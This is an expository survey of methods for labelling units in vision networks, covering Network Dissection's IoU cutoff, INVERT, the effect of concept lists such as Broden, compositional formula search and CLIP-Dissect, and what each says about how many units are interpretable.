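An IoU score also does not show why a match is poor. The unit may fire on too many other things, or it may miss most of the concept. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) therefore also reports the share of the unit's mask that lies on the concept (activation coverage) and the share of the concept that the mask covers (detection accuracy). *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* (2021) had already proposed the second measure. For one band of activations, labels based on human annotation had an average IoU of 0.077, while labels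 from a segmentation model had 0.276. Detection accuracy was almost the same, at 36% and 37%. The difference came from coverage, which was 9% for human annotation and 52% for the segmentation model. Coverage is more relevant to how many meanings a unit has, because a unit with several meanings will have much of its mask outside any one concept.

Bykov, Kopf and colleagues (2023) moved further away from IoU in *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition*. They were concerned that small positive scores might be due to chance. Their method, INVERT, averages a unit's activation map and measures how often a random image that contains the concept activates the unit more than a random image without it. This probability, the AUC, is 0.5 for a unit unrelated to the concept and 1 for a perfect separation. INVERT needs only a list of what each image contains, not outlines, and it comes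 with a standard significance test.

The output units of an object-detection network provide a check on the cutoff because the correct concept for each unit is known. Their average IoU was 0.84 with the correct labels and 0.008 with random wrong labels. The cutoff of 0.04 is much closer to the score for wrong labels than to the score for correct ones, although these units, unlike hidden units, had been trained to find exactly the labelled objects.

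Their results also give some reason to have a cutoff. They applied Network Dissection to four layers of networks trained on Places, then measured the AUC of each unit's best concept by IoU. In the layer where the best IoU averaged 0.058, the AUC averaged 0.84. In the layer where it averaged 0.012, the AUC averaged only 0.55, barely better than guessing. The other two layers fell in between on both measures. The IoU scores in the weakest layer were nearly identical, with a standard deviation of 0.0012. A cutoff of 0.04 would reject practically every unit in that layer, while a cutoff of 0.01 would accept most of them despite the layer's low AUC.

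However, the concept with the highest IoU for a unit is often not the one with the highest AUC. In the last block of a ResNet18, the concepts with the highest AUC had an average IoU of 0.006, so few of them would pass Network Dissection's cutoff. For one unit in an earlier layer, "car" had the highest IoU and "ocean" had the highest AUC. The IoU for "ocean" was zero, yet ocean scenes were among the images that activated the unit most. Some disagreement is expected, because a unit that activates strongly on one small lamp has a high peak activation but a low average.

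Bykov and colleagues also compared the methods on units with known labels. For the outputs of three ImageNet classifiers, INVERT identified the right concept in 73% to 87% of cases and Network Dissection in about 19%. These outputs are single numbers rather than maps, so Network Dissection could not use them to outline image regions. On two segmentation networks, whose outputs are maps, Network Dissection was right in 95% of cases and INVERT in 95% and 99%.

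The significance test doesn't settle where to set the cutoff. With ImageNet labels, INVERT may choose the best of 1,473 concepts. At a significance level of 0.005, a unit that responded to no particular concept would be expected to pass for about seven of them by chance, unless the test corrected for the number of concepts tried. With tens of thousands of images, even a very slight preference can be significant. A significant result is evidence that a unit prefers a concept, which is a much weaker claim than that the unit stands for it.

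In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 such measures, including IoU and the form of AUC that INVERT uses. They reasoned that a good measure should give a lower score when the concept becomes too narrow or too broad. They narrowed the concept by deleting half of its labels at random, and broadened it by adding as many random labels as it already had.

| Measure | Units whose score fell when half the labels were removed | Units whose score fell when the labels were doubled |
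|---|---|---|
| IoU | 94% | 99.8% |
| AUC as used by INVERT | 53% | 99.99% |
| Recall | 99% | 0% |
| Correlation | 99% | 99.9% |

IoU passes both tests. INVERT's measure fails the first, because the images that keep their labels activate the unit as strongly as before, and the ones that lose them are too few among thousands of others to affect the score much. It therefore tends to favour concepts that are too narrow. Bykov and colleagues had noticed this and let users set a minimum size for the concept. Recall, here the fraction of a unit's strongest images that show the concept, is essentially what the crowd workers measured in 2014. It never fell when the concept became too broad, so the crowd workers could not have distinguished a unit for dogs from a unit for animals by their count.

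Oikarinen and colleagues then tested each measure on units whose function is known, mostly classifier outputs, by checking whether it ranked correct labels above incorrect ones. On a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing is close to 0, correlation scored 0.88, IoU 0.81 and INVERT's measure 0.76. They had tuned IoU's activation threshold on a small sample of the units, so Network Dissection's fixed 0.5% might do worse. Correlation uses the activation values directly, while IoU reduces them to on or off, which they suggest loses information. They also suggest that no single threshold suits every unit.

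Replacing IoU with correlation would thus remove the activation threshold and probably improve the labels, but it would not remove the cutoff. These tests show which measure is best for choosing between labels for a unit, but even a measure that is excellent for this may not indicate how high the winning score must be for the unit to count as matched.

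## How far does the list of concepts decide the share?

Even with the cutoff fixed at 0.04, the share depends on which concepts are on the list. In the earlier of the two late AlexNet snapshots, 35 of the 102 matched units have a texture as their best match. If Broden had no textures, the same network's share could drop from 40% to as little as 26%.

### Missing and overly broad concepts

Zhou and colleagues give two examples of units that their method would miss. One responds to the corner of a room, which is hard to name and does not appear in Broden. The method can compare this unit only with concepts like "wall" and "ceiling", which cover far more of the image than the corner. The other responds to the leg of a wooden stool, for which the nearest concept is "chair".

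Suppose stool legs cover 0.05% of all pixels, and chairs, including stools and their legs, cover 1%. A unit is active on 0.5% of pixels, which include every stool leg but no other part of a chair. Against "stool leg", it scores 0.05/0.5, or 0.10. Against "chair", the overlap is the same, but the combined area is 0.5 + 1 − 0.05 = 1.45% of pixels, so the score is 0.034, too low to count as a match.

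A broad concept does not always have this effect. The unit would score 0.50 against "chair" and pass easily if its whole mask lay on one type of chair.

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) describes a unit that seems to detect vertical rails, a concept Broden does not label. The paper's method can join several concepts in one label, and it labeled this unit "cradle or bus or fire escape", all of which have vertical rails. Network Dissection would have to label the unit as one of these objects, or leave it unmatched if none scored above 0.04. Someone who saw only the joint label would probably call the unit polysemantic, although it seems to follow a single pattern.

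### What a longer list does

If the images and the outlines of the existing concepts stay the same, adding a concept to the list can raise a unit's best score but never lower it, so the matched share cannot fall. The number of unique concepts can still fall, for example if "living room" is added and becomes the best match for both a unit that had matched "lamp" and one that had matched "sofa".

Adding unrelated words to the list produces few extra matches, because chance scores lie far below the cutoff. But a unit that reacts to something simple, such as green, is more likely to match a concept if the list includes more green things. Deleting "grass" would lower the share in the barely trained conv4 from 43% to 38% or less, unless some of its grass units also pass the cutoff for another concept, such as "field".

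The share depends less on the length of the list than on whether it includes the concepts that units match. The 102 matched units in the late AlexNet snapshot cover 64 concepts. Without the other 1,133 concepts on the list, every matched unit would keep its label and score, so the share would still be 40%. Freiesleben points out that even in ResNet, whose units match the most distinct concepts, only about a quarter of the listed concepts match any unit.

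Many of the unused concepts may be hard for a network to pick out. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, trained simple classifiers to recognise each Broden concept from the features of an ImageNet network. On a measure of precision that adjusts for how rare a concept is, the median concept scored 7.6%, while the median scene class in Places scored 37.5%. A list can contain hundreds of concepts that no unit matches and still lack one that a unit might match, such as the corner of a room.

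A unit whose concept is missing from the list may also be counted as a match for the closest concept on it. Zhou and colleagues show a unit in conv4 of AlexNet that people described as "horizontal lines" and the program labelled "crosswalk". Broden has textures such as "striped", but no concept for lines that run in one direction. The unit counts as matched if its score for "crosswalk" is above 0.04, and the share does not reflect that the label is too narrow.

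### The tilt of Broden

About three quarters of the entries in Broden's six categories are objects or scenes. The list has only 47 textures and 11 colours, and no edges or curves. The scene labels and many of the object labels come from ADE, whose photographs show whole rooms, streets and landscapes, so the list includes many kinds of furniture and household items. It has far fewer labels for the fine distinctions that ImageNet networks learn. For example, more than a hundred of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are breeds of dog, which Broden's sources all label "dog".

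The list of concepts suits late layers better than early ones. In the first layer of AlexNet, people found 57 of the 96 units interpretable, almost all of them as colours or textures. Raters accepted 37% of the labels that Network Dissection gave these units, compared with 71% in the fifth layer. Bau and colleagues conclude that Broden's colours and textures can describe only a minority of the units in the first layer. A low share there is therefore weak evidence that the units have no clear meaning.

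The list probably also favours networks trained on scenes. Ramaswamy and colleagues took a network trained on Places and retrained its final step to reproduce the network's own predictions on other photographs. The retrained version agreed with the original on 75.7% of ADE images but only 63.7% of images from Pascal, another of Broden's sources. They take this as a sign that ADE is more like Places. Network Dissection finds more unique concepts in Places networks than in ImageNet networks, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to scenes being made up of many objects. They may be right, but a list drawn largely from scene photographs would also raise the count for Places networks relative to ImageNet networks.

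Even when a concept is on the list, its example images may not suit the network. According to *CoProNN* (2024), Broden's "striped" images show animals such as tigers and fish, while those for "dotted" and "chequered" show clothing and materials or come from drawing software. A unit that responds to spots on animals could therefore score poorly against "dotted".

### The lists in use

Later studies have kept different parts of Broden or replaced it. The last column of the table gives the possible range of the share for the AlexNet snapshot if Broden had only the categories in that row. The share is at the low end if none of the units that lose their best concept have a remaining concept above 0.04, and at the high end if all of them do.

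| List | Concepts | Categories | Possible share in AlexNet's conv5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Broden | 1,197 | All six | 40% |
| ADE20K part of Broden, used by Mu and Andreas | 1,105 | Scene, object, part, colour | 25–40% |
| Classes of the segmentation model of 2020 | 1,825 | Object, part, material, colour | 23–40% |
| Open word list | Chosen by the user | Any | Unknown |

ADE20K is the full name of the ADE collection. The longest list has the lowest minimum because it lacks both textures and scenes. These ranges account only for the loss of whole categories. The actual lists also differ in their images and in the concepts within each category, which could change the share further.

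If the list contained only objects, the range would be 21% to 40%. Bau and colleagues reported 32% for objects in a similar network, which may in effect be the share for an object-only list.

### One network, two lists

Isolating the effect of the list would require dissecting the same network on the same images with two different lists and comparing the shares. No published study appears to have done this.

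Ramaswamy and colleagues dissected the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places, once with the ADE20K part of Broden and once with the Pascal part. Of the layer's 512 units, 123 passed the 0.04 threshold both times, so the share was at least 24% with each list. They do not report the exact share for either list.

The labels changed far more than one would expect if they described the units well. Of the 123 units, 69 received radically different labels, according to the paper's appendix (the main text says 60). The other 54, or 11% of the layer, matched the same or a similar concept with both lists.

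Some of the 54 changes are only in wording or emphasis, such as a unit labelled "runway" with ADE20K and "airplane" with Pascal. The others are harder to explain that way. Seven of the 123 units are labelled "pool table" with ADE20K, but with Pascal they each get a different label: "airplane", "ceiling", "horse", "food", "bird", "motorbike" and "TV monitor".

One possible explanation is that these units are polysemantic and get labelled with a different meaning in each collection. Ramaswamy and colleagues reject this because only 7 of the 69 units scored above 0.04 for both of their labels. But this check can miss mixed units when a concept is rare in one of the collections. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20K images. If dogs filled a tenth of each of those ADE20K images, they would cover 0.05% of the collection's pixels, and a unit active on 0.5% of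 pixels could score at most 0.10 for "dog". A unit that fired on only some of the dogs could easily score below 0.04, even if dogs were one of its main meanings.

The images changed along with the list of concepts, so the study cannot show how much of the difference is due to the list. Pascal's bedroom photographs, for instance, tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20K's show the whole room.

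*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* uses ADE20K's validation photographs to label units of a ResNet-18 trained on Places, once with the usual labels and once with an extended set of 847 classes, so the kind of image stays the same. It divides each unit's activations into five ranges and allows up to three concepts per label. In the four weaker ranges, the average IoU hardly differs between the two sets. The table shows the results for the strongest range.

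| Strongest activations | Usual labels (512 units) | 847 classes (50 units) |
|---|---|---|
| Average IoU with human annotation | 0.070 | 0.098 |
| Part of the concept that the unit covers | 14% | 24% |
| Part of the unit's active area that lies on the concept | 18% | 20% |
| Average IoU with a segmentation model that has its own fixed list | 0.065 | 0.071 |

The last row is a control, because the segmentation model uses the same list in both columns. Its small rise therefore probably comes from the choice of 50 units. The rise with human annotation is more than four times as large, so most of it is probably due to the extended list.

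However, the longer list improved the scores mainly by adding narrower concepts, which the units cover more fully. The share of a unit's active area that fell within its label barely changed, and about 80% of the active area still lay outside the label, even with up to three concepts to choose from. A longer list could therefore raise the matched share without showing that more units respond to only one thing.

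### Lists without hand-drawn outlines

Open-vocabulary segmentation removes the need to draw outlines for every new concept. The user writes a list of words, and a model trained on images and text labels each pixel with the word that fits it best. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* replaces human annotations with masks made this way by a model called CAT-Seg.

With ADE20K's own words, the new masks gave similar scores to the human ones, with an average IoU of 0.079 for the strongest activations, compared with 0.070. But the two sets of labels shared only 56% of their concepts for those activations. Some of the disagreements were between near-synonyms, such as "CD player" and "video player". Others were mistakes by the segmentation model, which often labelled vertical tanks as arcade machines.

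The main advantage is that users can add missing words. One unit appeared to respond to shop windows, which ADE20K does not label, and its best label was "trade name", with an IoU of 0.093. Adding the missing words gave a more suitable label and a higher score. The old score was already well above the 0.04 threshold, so the missing concept had made the unit's label less accurate but had not kept the unit out of the matched share.

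The list matters more for specialised networks. The paper also examined 2,048 units of a ResNet-50 trained to tell bird species apart, using a list of species, colours, shapes and body parts in addition to ADE20K's words. COCO, in the table below, is a collection of photographs of everyday objects.

| Concepts and masks | Images | Average IoU, strongest activations |
|---|---|---|
| ADE20K's labels, human annotation | ADE20K | 0.052 |
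| COCO's classes, model trained on COCO | Birds | 0.029 |
| Bird list, OpenSeed (trained on COCO) | Birds | 0.042 |
| Bird list, CAT-Seg | Birds | 0.077 |

The two COCO-trained models share the same type of image-processing network, so the rise from 0.029 to 0.042 is the best indication of what the bird list contributes. The further rise to 0.077 comes from a different segmentation model, so the list does not account for the whole gain.

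COCO's classes illustrate the problem of the stool leg and the chair. They yielded labels such as "bird" and "animal", which contained 67% of the units' active area, but the units covered only 3% of the labelled area. With the bird list and CAT-Seg, the units covered 13% of the labelled area, but the labels contained only 19% of the active area. The labels from the bird list have a higher IoU, although those from COCO account for more of the units' activity. This is partly because the photographs all show birds, so the label "bird" can easily contain much of the active area.

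The ADE20K result is a reason not to rely on a high score. One of the best-matched concepts in the bird network was "pool table", with an IoU of 0.328, far above any score in the AlexNet snapshots. The paper calls such matches artefacts of showing the network things it never learned. Some may instead be left over from earlier training, since bird classifiers often start from networks trained on ImageNet, which has a class for pool tables. In a survey of 100 people, the ADE20K labels scored 1.51 out of 5 for relevance to the task, compared with 4.30 for those from the bird list.

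Medical networks also need their own list of concepts. *Expert identification of visual primitives used by CNNs during mammogram classification* (2018) applied Network Dissection to four networks that classify mammograms. It focused on their final convolutional layers, where units seemed most likely to match the visual categories radiologists use.

With an open list, the segmentation model must give every pixel some word, so if the list lacks the right one, the model assigns a wrong one and distorts that word's score. Words such as "animal" and "cat" also compete for the same pixels. Adding a word can therefore lower the scores of other concepts, so the rule that a longer list never reduces the share no longer holds. Memory also limits the number of words, and a list of 10,000 common English words is not yet practical.

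The models are also worst at abstract patterns, the kind of concept that Broden lacks most. Their developers typically train them with phrases like "a photo of a tree", which suit objects but not patterns. Even if an open list includes the right word for a unit that responds to lines, edges or rails, the model may still produce a poor mask.

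## Do combinations of concepts account for the units that single concepts miss?

Broden has no label for vertical rails, but "cradle or bus or fire escape" picks out many things that have them. If many unmatched units resemble the rail unit, labels that join several concepts should describe them. Mu and Andreas searched for such labels for all 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, the version of Places with 365 kinds of scene. With three concepts per label, 38 of the first 40 units pass the usual IoU cutoff of 0.04. However, most of the units Mu and Andreas judged polysemantic also pass it.

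### How the search builds a label

A compositional explanation joins concepts with AND, OR and NOT, which act pixel by pixel on the labelled regions. "Water OR river" covers every pixel that has either label, and "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" leaves out the blue ones. The resulting region's IoU with the unit's mask can be calculated as for a single concept, using the same activation threshold as Network Dissection.

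Mu and Andreas used the 1,105 concepts in the ADE20K part of Broden. With three ways to attach each new concept (OR, AND, and AND NOT), there are about 12 billion ways to build a formula of three concepts, too many to score one by one. They therefore used beam search, which develops only the most promising candidates:

1. Score every single concept and keep the ten best.
2. Attach every concept to each of the ten in all three ways, which gives about 33,000 new formulas.
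3. Keep the ten best formulas and repeat step 2 until they reach the maximum length.

The length of a formula is the number of concepts in it, so a search with a maximum length of 1 is Network Dissection.

### When an extra concept helps

Let *o* be the overlap between the unit's mask and the current label, and *u* the total area they cover, so that the IoU is o/u. Joining another concept with OR adds some new area to the label. If *a* of this area lies inside the mask and *b* lies outside, the new score is

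(o + a) / (u + b)

This is higher than the old score whenever a/b is greater than o/u. For a label with an IoU of 0.05, adding another concept raises the score if the unit covers more than about 5% of the area the concept adds. With AND NOT, removing an area raises the score if a/b for that area is less than the current IoU.

Joining concepts with OR raises a unit's score by the same amount whether or not the concepts are related. Suppose one unit fires on tennis, badminton and volleyball courts, and another fires on lamps, dogs and trains. Each concept covers 0.5% of all pixels, and no concepts overlap. Each unit's mask also covers 0.5% of pixels, split equally among its three concepts. Most people would call only the second unit polysemantic, but both units score 0.20 with one concept and 0.33 with all three joined by OR.

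### Unit 106

The best-known example of the method is unit 106, which Network Dissection labels "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A formula of three concepts raises the IoU to 0.12, and one of ten raises it to 0.17. The ten-concept formula joins eight places with OR (bullrings, pitches, baseball fields and stadiums, batter's boxes, and courts for tennis, badminton and volleyball) and excludes football fields and railings. Mu and Andreas conclude that the unit detects sports fields in general, except football fields.

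This label describes the unit much better than "bullring" does, but it doesn't change the matched share, because the unit had already passed the cutoff with the wrong label. The unit may also still fire on some of what the new label excludes. With an IoU of about 0.17, removing football fields from the label, for example, raises the score as long as the unit is on in less than about 14% of their area.

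### The gain across the layer

Across all 512 units, the average IoU rises from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten, an increase of 68%. Formulas with more than ten concepts add little.

The labels also become more distinctive as they combine more concepts. With one concept, each label applies to 2.6 units on average, and "pool table" applies to 15. Only 42% of these labels apply to just one unit. There are about 196 different labels, so roughly 82 units, or 16% of the layer, have a label that no other unit shares. The share of labels that apply to just one unit rises to 97% with three concepts and 100% with ten.

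Mu and Andreas take this as a sign that units are much more specialised than Network Dissection suggests. They may be right, but the figure is weak evidence. With billions of formulas available for 512 units, even two units that do almost the same thing will usually get different labels. At length 3, for example, three units share the label "sink OR toilet OR bathtub" and two others share "sink OR toilet OR countertop", although all five seem to respond to much the same kind of room.

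### The 69% and the 31%

To check whether the formulas made sense, Mu and Andreas inspected a random sample of 128 units by hand, using the formulas of up to ten concepts. They judged that 88 units (69%) had learned a meaningful combination and that the other 40 (31%) were polysemantic, meaning they fired for at least some unrelated concepts. They divided the 88 into three kinds.

| Kind of unit | Units | Share of the 128 | Example |
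|---|---|---|---|
| The concepts look alike and their names are related | 50 | 39% | Towers, or things found in bathrooms |
| The concepts look alike but their names are unrelated | 28 | 22% | Cradles, buses and fire escapes, which all have vertical rails |
| One concept with another excluded | 10 | 8% | Water or rivers that are not blue |

The second kind is the most relevant to the words missing from Broden. An automatic check of whether the words in a formula are related would wrongly class these 28 units as polysemantic, because a person has to look at the images to notice the rails.

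The 31% comes from a sample of 128 units in a layer of 512, so sampling error alone is about seven percentage points either way. The figure also depends on the length of the formulas, because a one-concept label cannot reveal a second meaning and a ten-concept label has many chances to include something unrelated. It might well have been lower if the inspectors had seen formulas of three concepts.

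The 31% also measures something different from the unmatched share in Network Dissection, because it depends on human judgement of whether the concepts in a formula belong together rather than on a score.

Mu and Andreas list scores and verdicts for the first 40 units of the layer, so readers can compare the two. The table covers 37 of these units.

| Verdict | Units | Above 0.04 with one concept | Above 0.04 with three | Average IoU with one | Average IoU with three |
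|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Related in look and name | 15 | 13 | 15 | 0.068 | 0.101 |
| Related in look only | 9 | 4 | 9 | 0.043 | 0.066 |
| Polysemantic | 13 | 7 | 11 | 0.048 | 0.068 |

Single concepts miss 13 of these units, and seven of the 13 have a meaningful combination, so combinations account for about half of the missed units in this small sample. The other six are polysemantic, but so are seven of the 24 units that a single concept does match, including one whose score of 0.106 for "pool table" is among the highest in the list.

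Across all 40 units, the matched share rises from 65% with one concept to 95% with three. That 95% includes 11 of the 13 polysemantic units, so it isn't the share of units that stand for one thing. The test is much easier with three concepts because the cutoff stays at 0.04 while billions of labels are added.

The size of the gain does not separate the polysemantic units from the others either. Using three concepts raises the average score of the polysemantic units by 42%, compared with about 50% for the others. With ten concepts, unit 16's score more than triples, from 0.031 to 0.112, as does unit 106's. Mu and Andreas call unit 16 polysemantic, and its formula includes skating rinks, gyms, windmills, fire escapes and a subway corridor.

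### How much of the gain is automatic?

Allowing longer formulas can never lower a unit's best score, because the search can always keep the shorter formula. *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* compared three-concept formulas with single concepts in the same layer and found that the formula had the higher IoU for 99.8% of units. The average IoU rose from 0.059 to 0.099, but some increase was guaranteed, so its size is informative only if the same search would raise IoU less on masks unrelated to the images.

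One way to test this would be to assign each unit's masks to other images at random and repeat the search. The masks would keep their sizes and shapes but lose their connection to what the images show. No published study appears to have reported how scores rise under this control as combinations get longer. Bykov and colleagues compared the best scores with those of randomly chosen labels, but only for single concepts.

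The shuffled scores would probably be far below 0.099, because a random mask's average IoU stays below 0.005 even for regions made by joining many concepts. The search could still find matches by chance, especially among rare concepts, a few of which appear in fewer than five images. Choosing each formula on half of the images and scoring it on the other half would show how much of the score is due to chance.

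Even if the formulas passed both tests, this would show only that a unit reliably fires on the things listed, not that those things have anything in common. An artificial mask made from half of a lamp unit's mask and half of a dog unit's would also pass, with the label "lamp OR dog".

A comparison of layers is the closest thing to a control in the published results. Bykov and colleagues ran the search on four layers of networks trained on Places365 and measured the AUC of each label, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

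| Layer | IoU with one concept | IoU with three | AUC with one concept | AUC with three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, layer 4 | 0.058 | 0.085 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| ResNet-18, layer 3 | 0.012 | 0.024 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| DenseNet-161, final features | 0.036 | 0.050 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| DenseNet-161, dense block 4 | 0.015 | 0.036 | 0.69 | 0.68 |

The IoU rises in every layer, while the AUC hardly changes. In layer 3 of ResNet-18, the IoU nearly doubles, but the labels still predict which images will activate a unit little better than chance. A large percentage gain in IoU therefore does not mean that the labels explain the units well.

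The effect is more extreme when the search maximizes AUC instead. With two concepts, the best AUC averages more than 0.995 in all four layers, up from about 0.89 with one. This is probably because AND can narrow a label down to a handful of images, and with so many pairs to choose from, the search nearly always finds a handful that activates the unit strongly. That is more plausible than nearly every unit in four layers being an almost perfect detector of some pair of concepts. IoU offers some protection against such narrow labels, because a label that covers only a few images can't score well.

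### What the extra concepts add

Unlike IoU, detection accuracy does not automatically rise as formulas get longer. *Detection Accuracy for Evaluating Compositional Explanations of Units* defines it as the share of images containing the labelled content in which the unit fires on that content. On this measure, the single concept scores higher than the three-concept formula for 56% of ResNet-18 units, and the formula scores higher for 43%. In AlexNet, the formula scores higher for 61% of units.

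However, this measure can favor a single concept that is too narrow. If two concepts never appear in the same image, the detection accuracy of "A OR B" is a weighted average of the accuracies for A and B, so it cannot exceed the higher of the two. A unit for sports fields might detect bullrings more reliably than tennis courts, and "bullring" would then score higher than "bullring OR tennis court" even though it leaves out the tennis courts. The 43% of cases in which the longer formula describes something the unit detects more consistently are therefore stronger evidence than the 56%.

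When the search stopped once detection accuracy no longer improved, 245 of the 512 units kept a single concept. For 179 of them, in the paper's judgment, this concept already sums up what the longer formula lists. By that standard, combinations are unnecessary for at least a third of the layer's units.

A more direct check is to measure how much of a unit's activity the formula covers. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) did this for the same kind of network in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*. Going from one concept to three raised the average IoU from 0.05 to 0.08, but the share of the area where the unit fires most strongly that lay inside the label rose only from 14% to 15%. In AlexNet it fell from 15% to 14%. The extra concepts mostly produce a label whose size fits the unit better. About 85% of the unit's most active area is still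 outside the label, so the formulas leave most of the unit's behaviour unexplained, including in units that pass the cutoff.

Some of that remainder may be due to coarse activation maps. Mu and Andreas also suggest noisy activations, mistakes by the unit, and concepts missing from Broden.

There is also some evidence that the formulas capture real behaviour. Mu and Andreas found that the network classified scenes more accurately on images that activated a unit with a high-scoring formula. The correlation was modest, at 0.31, but it became stronger as the formulas grew longer. They also used the formulas to predict mistakes. One unit that contributes to the prediction "clean room" has a formula that includes igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a photograph of a corridor, the network's prediction changed from "corridor" to "clean room", so in this unit at least, the igloo term was a second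 trigger and not an accident of the search.

### Labelling the weaker activations

All these formulas describe only the top 0.5% of a unit's activations. La Rosa and colleagues extended the method to the rest. They clustered each unit's activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest, and searched for a formula of up to three concepts for each range. The first two columns of figures below are averages for the last layer of ResNet-18, and the third comes from a random sample of 128 units.

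| Activation range | Average IoU | Active area inside the label | Units with a default label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 54% | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 49% | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 33% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 25% | 0% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 22% | 0% |

A default label is usually a union of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey", sometimes mixed with a general concept like "sky". La Rosa and colleagues call these labels the default because every range received such labels when they ran the search on untrained networks too. So the highest scores in the table go to labels that give almost no information about what the network has learned. As with a loose activation threshold, a large mask easily overlaps with common colours.

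The untrained networks are a partial control. They show that a high IoU for a formula can be meaningless when the mask is large. They also give some support to Mu and Andreas's formulas, since none of the 128 sampled units has a default label in the strongest range. But La Rosa and colleagues describe only the untrained networks' labels, not how their scores rose with formula length, so the control does not show how much of the gain from 0.059 to 0.099 comes from the search.

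One remedy is to correct the score for chance. La Rosa and colleagues describe a variant of IoU called ImRoU, which takes the overlap and subtracts a multiple of the overlap expected if the unit's active pixels were scattered at random over each image. This penalises large labels that the unit covers only thinly, such as colours and whole scenes.

The weaker ranges also affect the network's predictions. Blanking out the top 0.5% of activations changed 12.9% of predictions, while blanking out one of the five ranges changed between 9.7% and 13.8%, depending on the range. The ranges differ in size, so the figures cannot be used to rank them by importance, but they do show that a label for the strongest activations leaves out much of what a unit contributes.

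La Rosa and colleagues also inspected 128 units by hand, and counted a unit as having one meaning only if its labels were related across all five activation ranges. About 15% met this standard, and about 85% were polysemantic. Unit 455 met it because it responds to streets in all five ranges, in increasingly specific settings as the activation rises. Unit 368 is polysemantic, responding to windmills, closets and amusement parks in different ranges.

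The gap between 31% and 85% comes mostly from different definitions. A unit with five labels of up to three concepts each has more chances to look inconsistent than a unit with one label, and the weaker ranges are harder to describe. Default labels alone can't explain the 85%. They appear in the weakest range of 93% of units, so the inspectors must have disregarded them in at least some of the units that passed. La Rosa and colleagues note that the judgements are subjective and the figures only indicative.

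Someone who wants to know what a unit detects when it fires strongly could reasonably use the 31%. Replacing the unit with a description and predicting its effect on later layers would also require the weaker activations, for which 85% is the better figure.

### Formulas that beam search missed

Beam search can miss the best formula because it may drop a concept that scores poorly on its own before trying the combination that would make it useful. Some units may therefore look unexplained only because the search failed.

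*Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026) presents a search that avoids this problem. For each partial formula, the search calculates the highest score that any extension could reach. If this is lower than a score that another formula is certain to reach, it discards the partial formula and all its extensions. This leaves few enough formulas to search completely, so the search finds the best formula of up to three concepts that can be built by adding one concept at a time. With the full Broden list, it takes about an hour and a half per unit, roughly the same as the original beam search.

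They compared the results with those of a beam search that kept five candidates at each step. The table averages scores over the units for which the two searches gave different formulas.

| Network | Units with different formulas | IoU with beam search | IoU with the optimal search |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 9% | 0.073 | 0.077 |
| AlexNet | 23% | 0.046 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet-161 | 39% | 0.039 | 0.041 |

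Beam search misses the best formula fairly often, but usually by very little. Even in DenseNet-161, where beam search does worst, finding the best formula gives an average improvement of only 0.002. Search errors therefore cannot account for the large part of each unit's activity that the formulas do not cover.

A small improvement can still move a unit across the cutoff. For one unit, beam search found "(table OR sink) AND white", which scores 0.036. The optimal formula, "(white AND table) OR sink", uses the same three concepts but does not require sinks to be white, and it scores 0.040.

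Sometimes the two formulas have the same score but suggest different things about the unit. Beam search labelled one unit "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room", which suggests that it ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but none of the images show one there, so nothing supports this. The optimal search returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which applies the exclusion only to flowers, where there are images to test it. Both formulas cover exactly the same pixels, so their IoU is the same, but anyone judging whether a unit's concepts belong together may reach a different verdict depending on which formula they see.

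## What share do CLIP-based methods report?

Compositional explanations still need a fixed list of concepts and people to outline each one. In *CLIP-Dissect*, Oikarinen and Weng (2022) removed both requirements by using a second network to match words to a unit's images. They count 69.7% of the units in a ResNet-18 trained on Places365 as interpretable, and 77.8% of those in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Both shares are far above the 40% that Network Dissection gives for AlexNet, but they depend on the second network's matches instead of human outlines.

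### From top images to a word

CLIP is a model that learned from a very large number of images with matching text. It turns any image and any piece of text into a list of numbers, and its training made the two lists similar when the image and the text belong together. It can therefore score how well a word fits an image that nobody has labelled. CLIP-Dissect uses these scores in three steps:

1. Score every probing image against every word on a list, usually the 20,000 most common English words.
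2. Run the same images through the network under study, and average each unit's activation map to get one number per image.
3. For each unit, choose the word that best fits the images with the highest numbers.

This takes less than four minutes for five layers of ResNet-50, compared with more than four hours for Network Dissection.

The third step needs a measure of fit. Oikarinen and Weng tried four and got the best results with one they call SoftWPMI. It first converts CLIP's scores for an image *x* into probabilities p(t|x), which add up to 1 over all the words *t* on the list. It then multiplies one factor per image to get the fit between unit *k* and word *t*:

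F(k, t) = Π [1 + w(x) · (p(t|x) − 1)]

The weight w(x) falls evenly from 0.998 for the unit's top image to 0.97 for its 100th, and is 0 for every other image. An image with a weight of 0 has a factor of 1 and drops out, so only the top 100 images count. Finally, the measure compares the unit with the rest of its layer:

SoftWPMI(k, t) = log F(k, t) − log (average of F(j, t) over all units *j* in the layer)

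A word scores high if it fits this unit's top images much better than it fits the average unit's. This keeps vague words that suit almost any image from scoring highest.

It also makes a unit's score depend on the other units in its layer, whereas an IoU score does not depend on them. Suppose a layer has four units that fit "lamp" in the ratio 8 : 2 : 1 : 1. The average is 3, so the first unit scores log(8/3), or 0.98. If the second and third units fitted "lamp" as well as the first, the average would be 6.25 and the first unit's score would drop to 0.25, although the unit itself had not changed.

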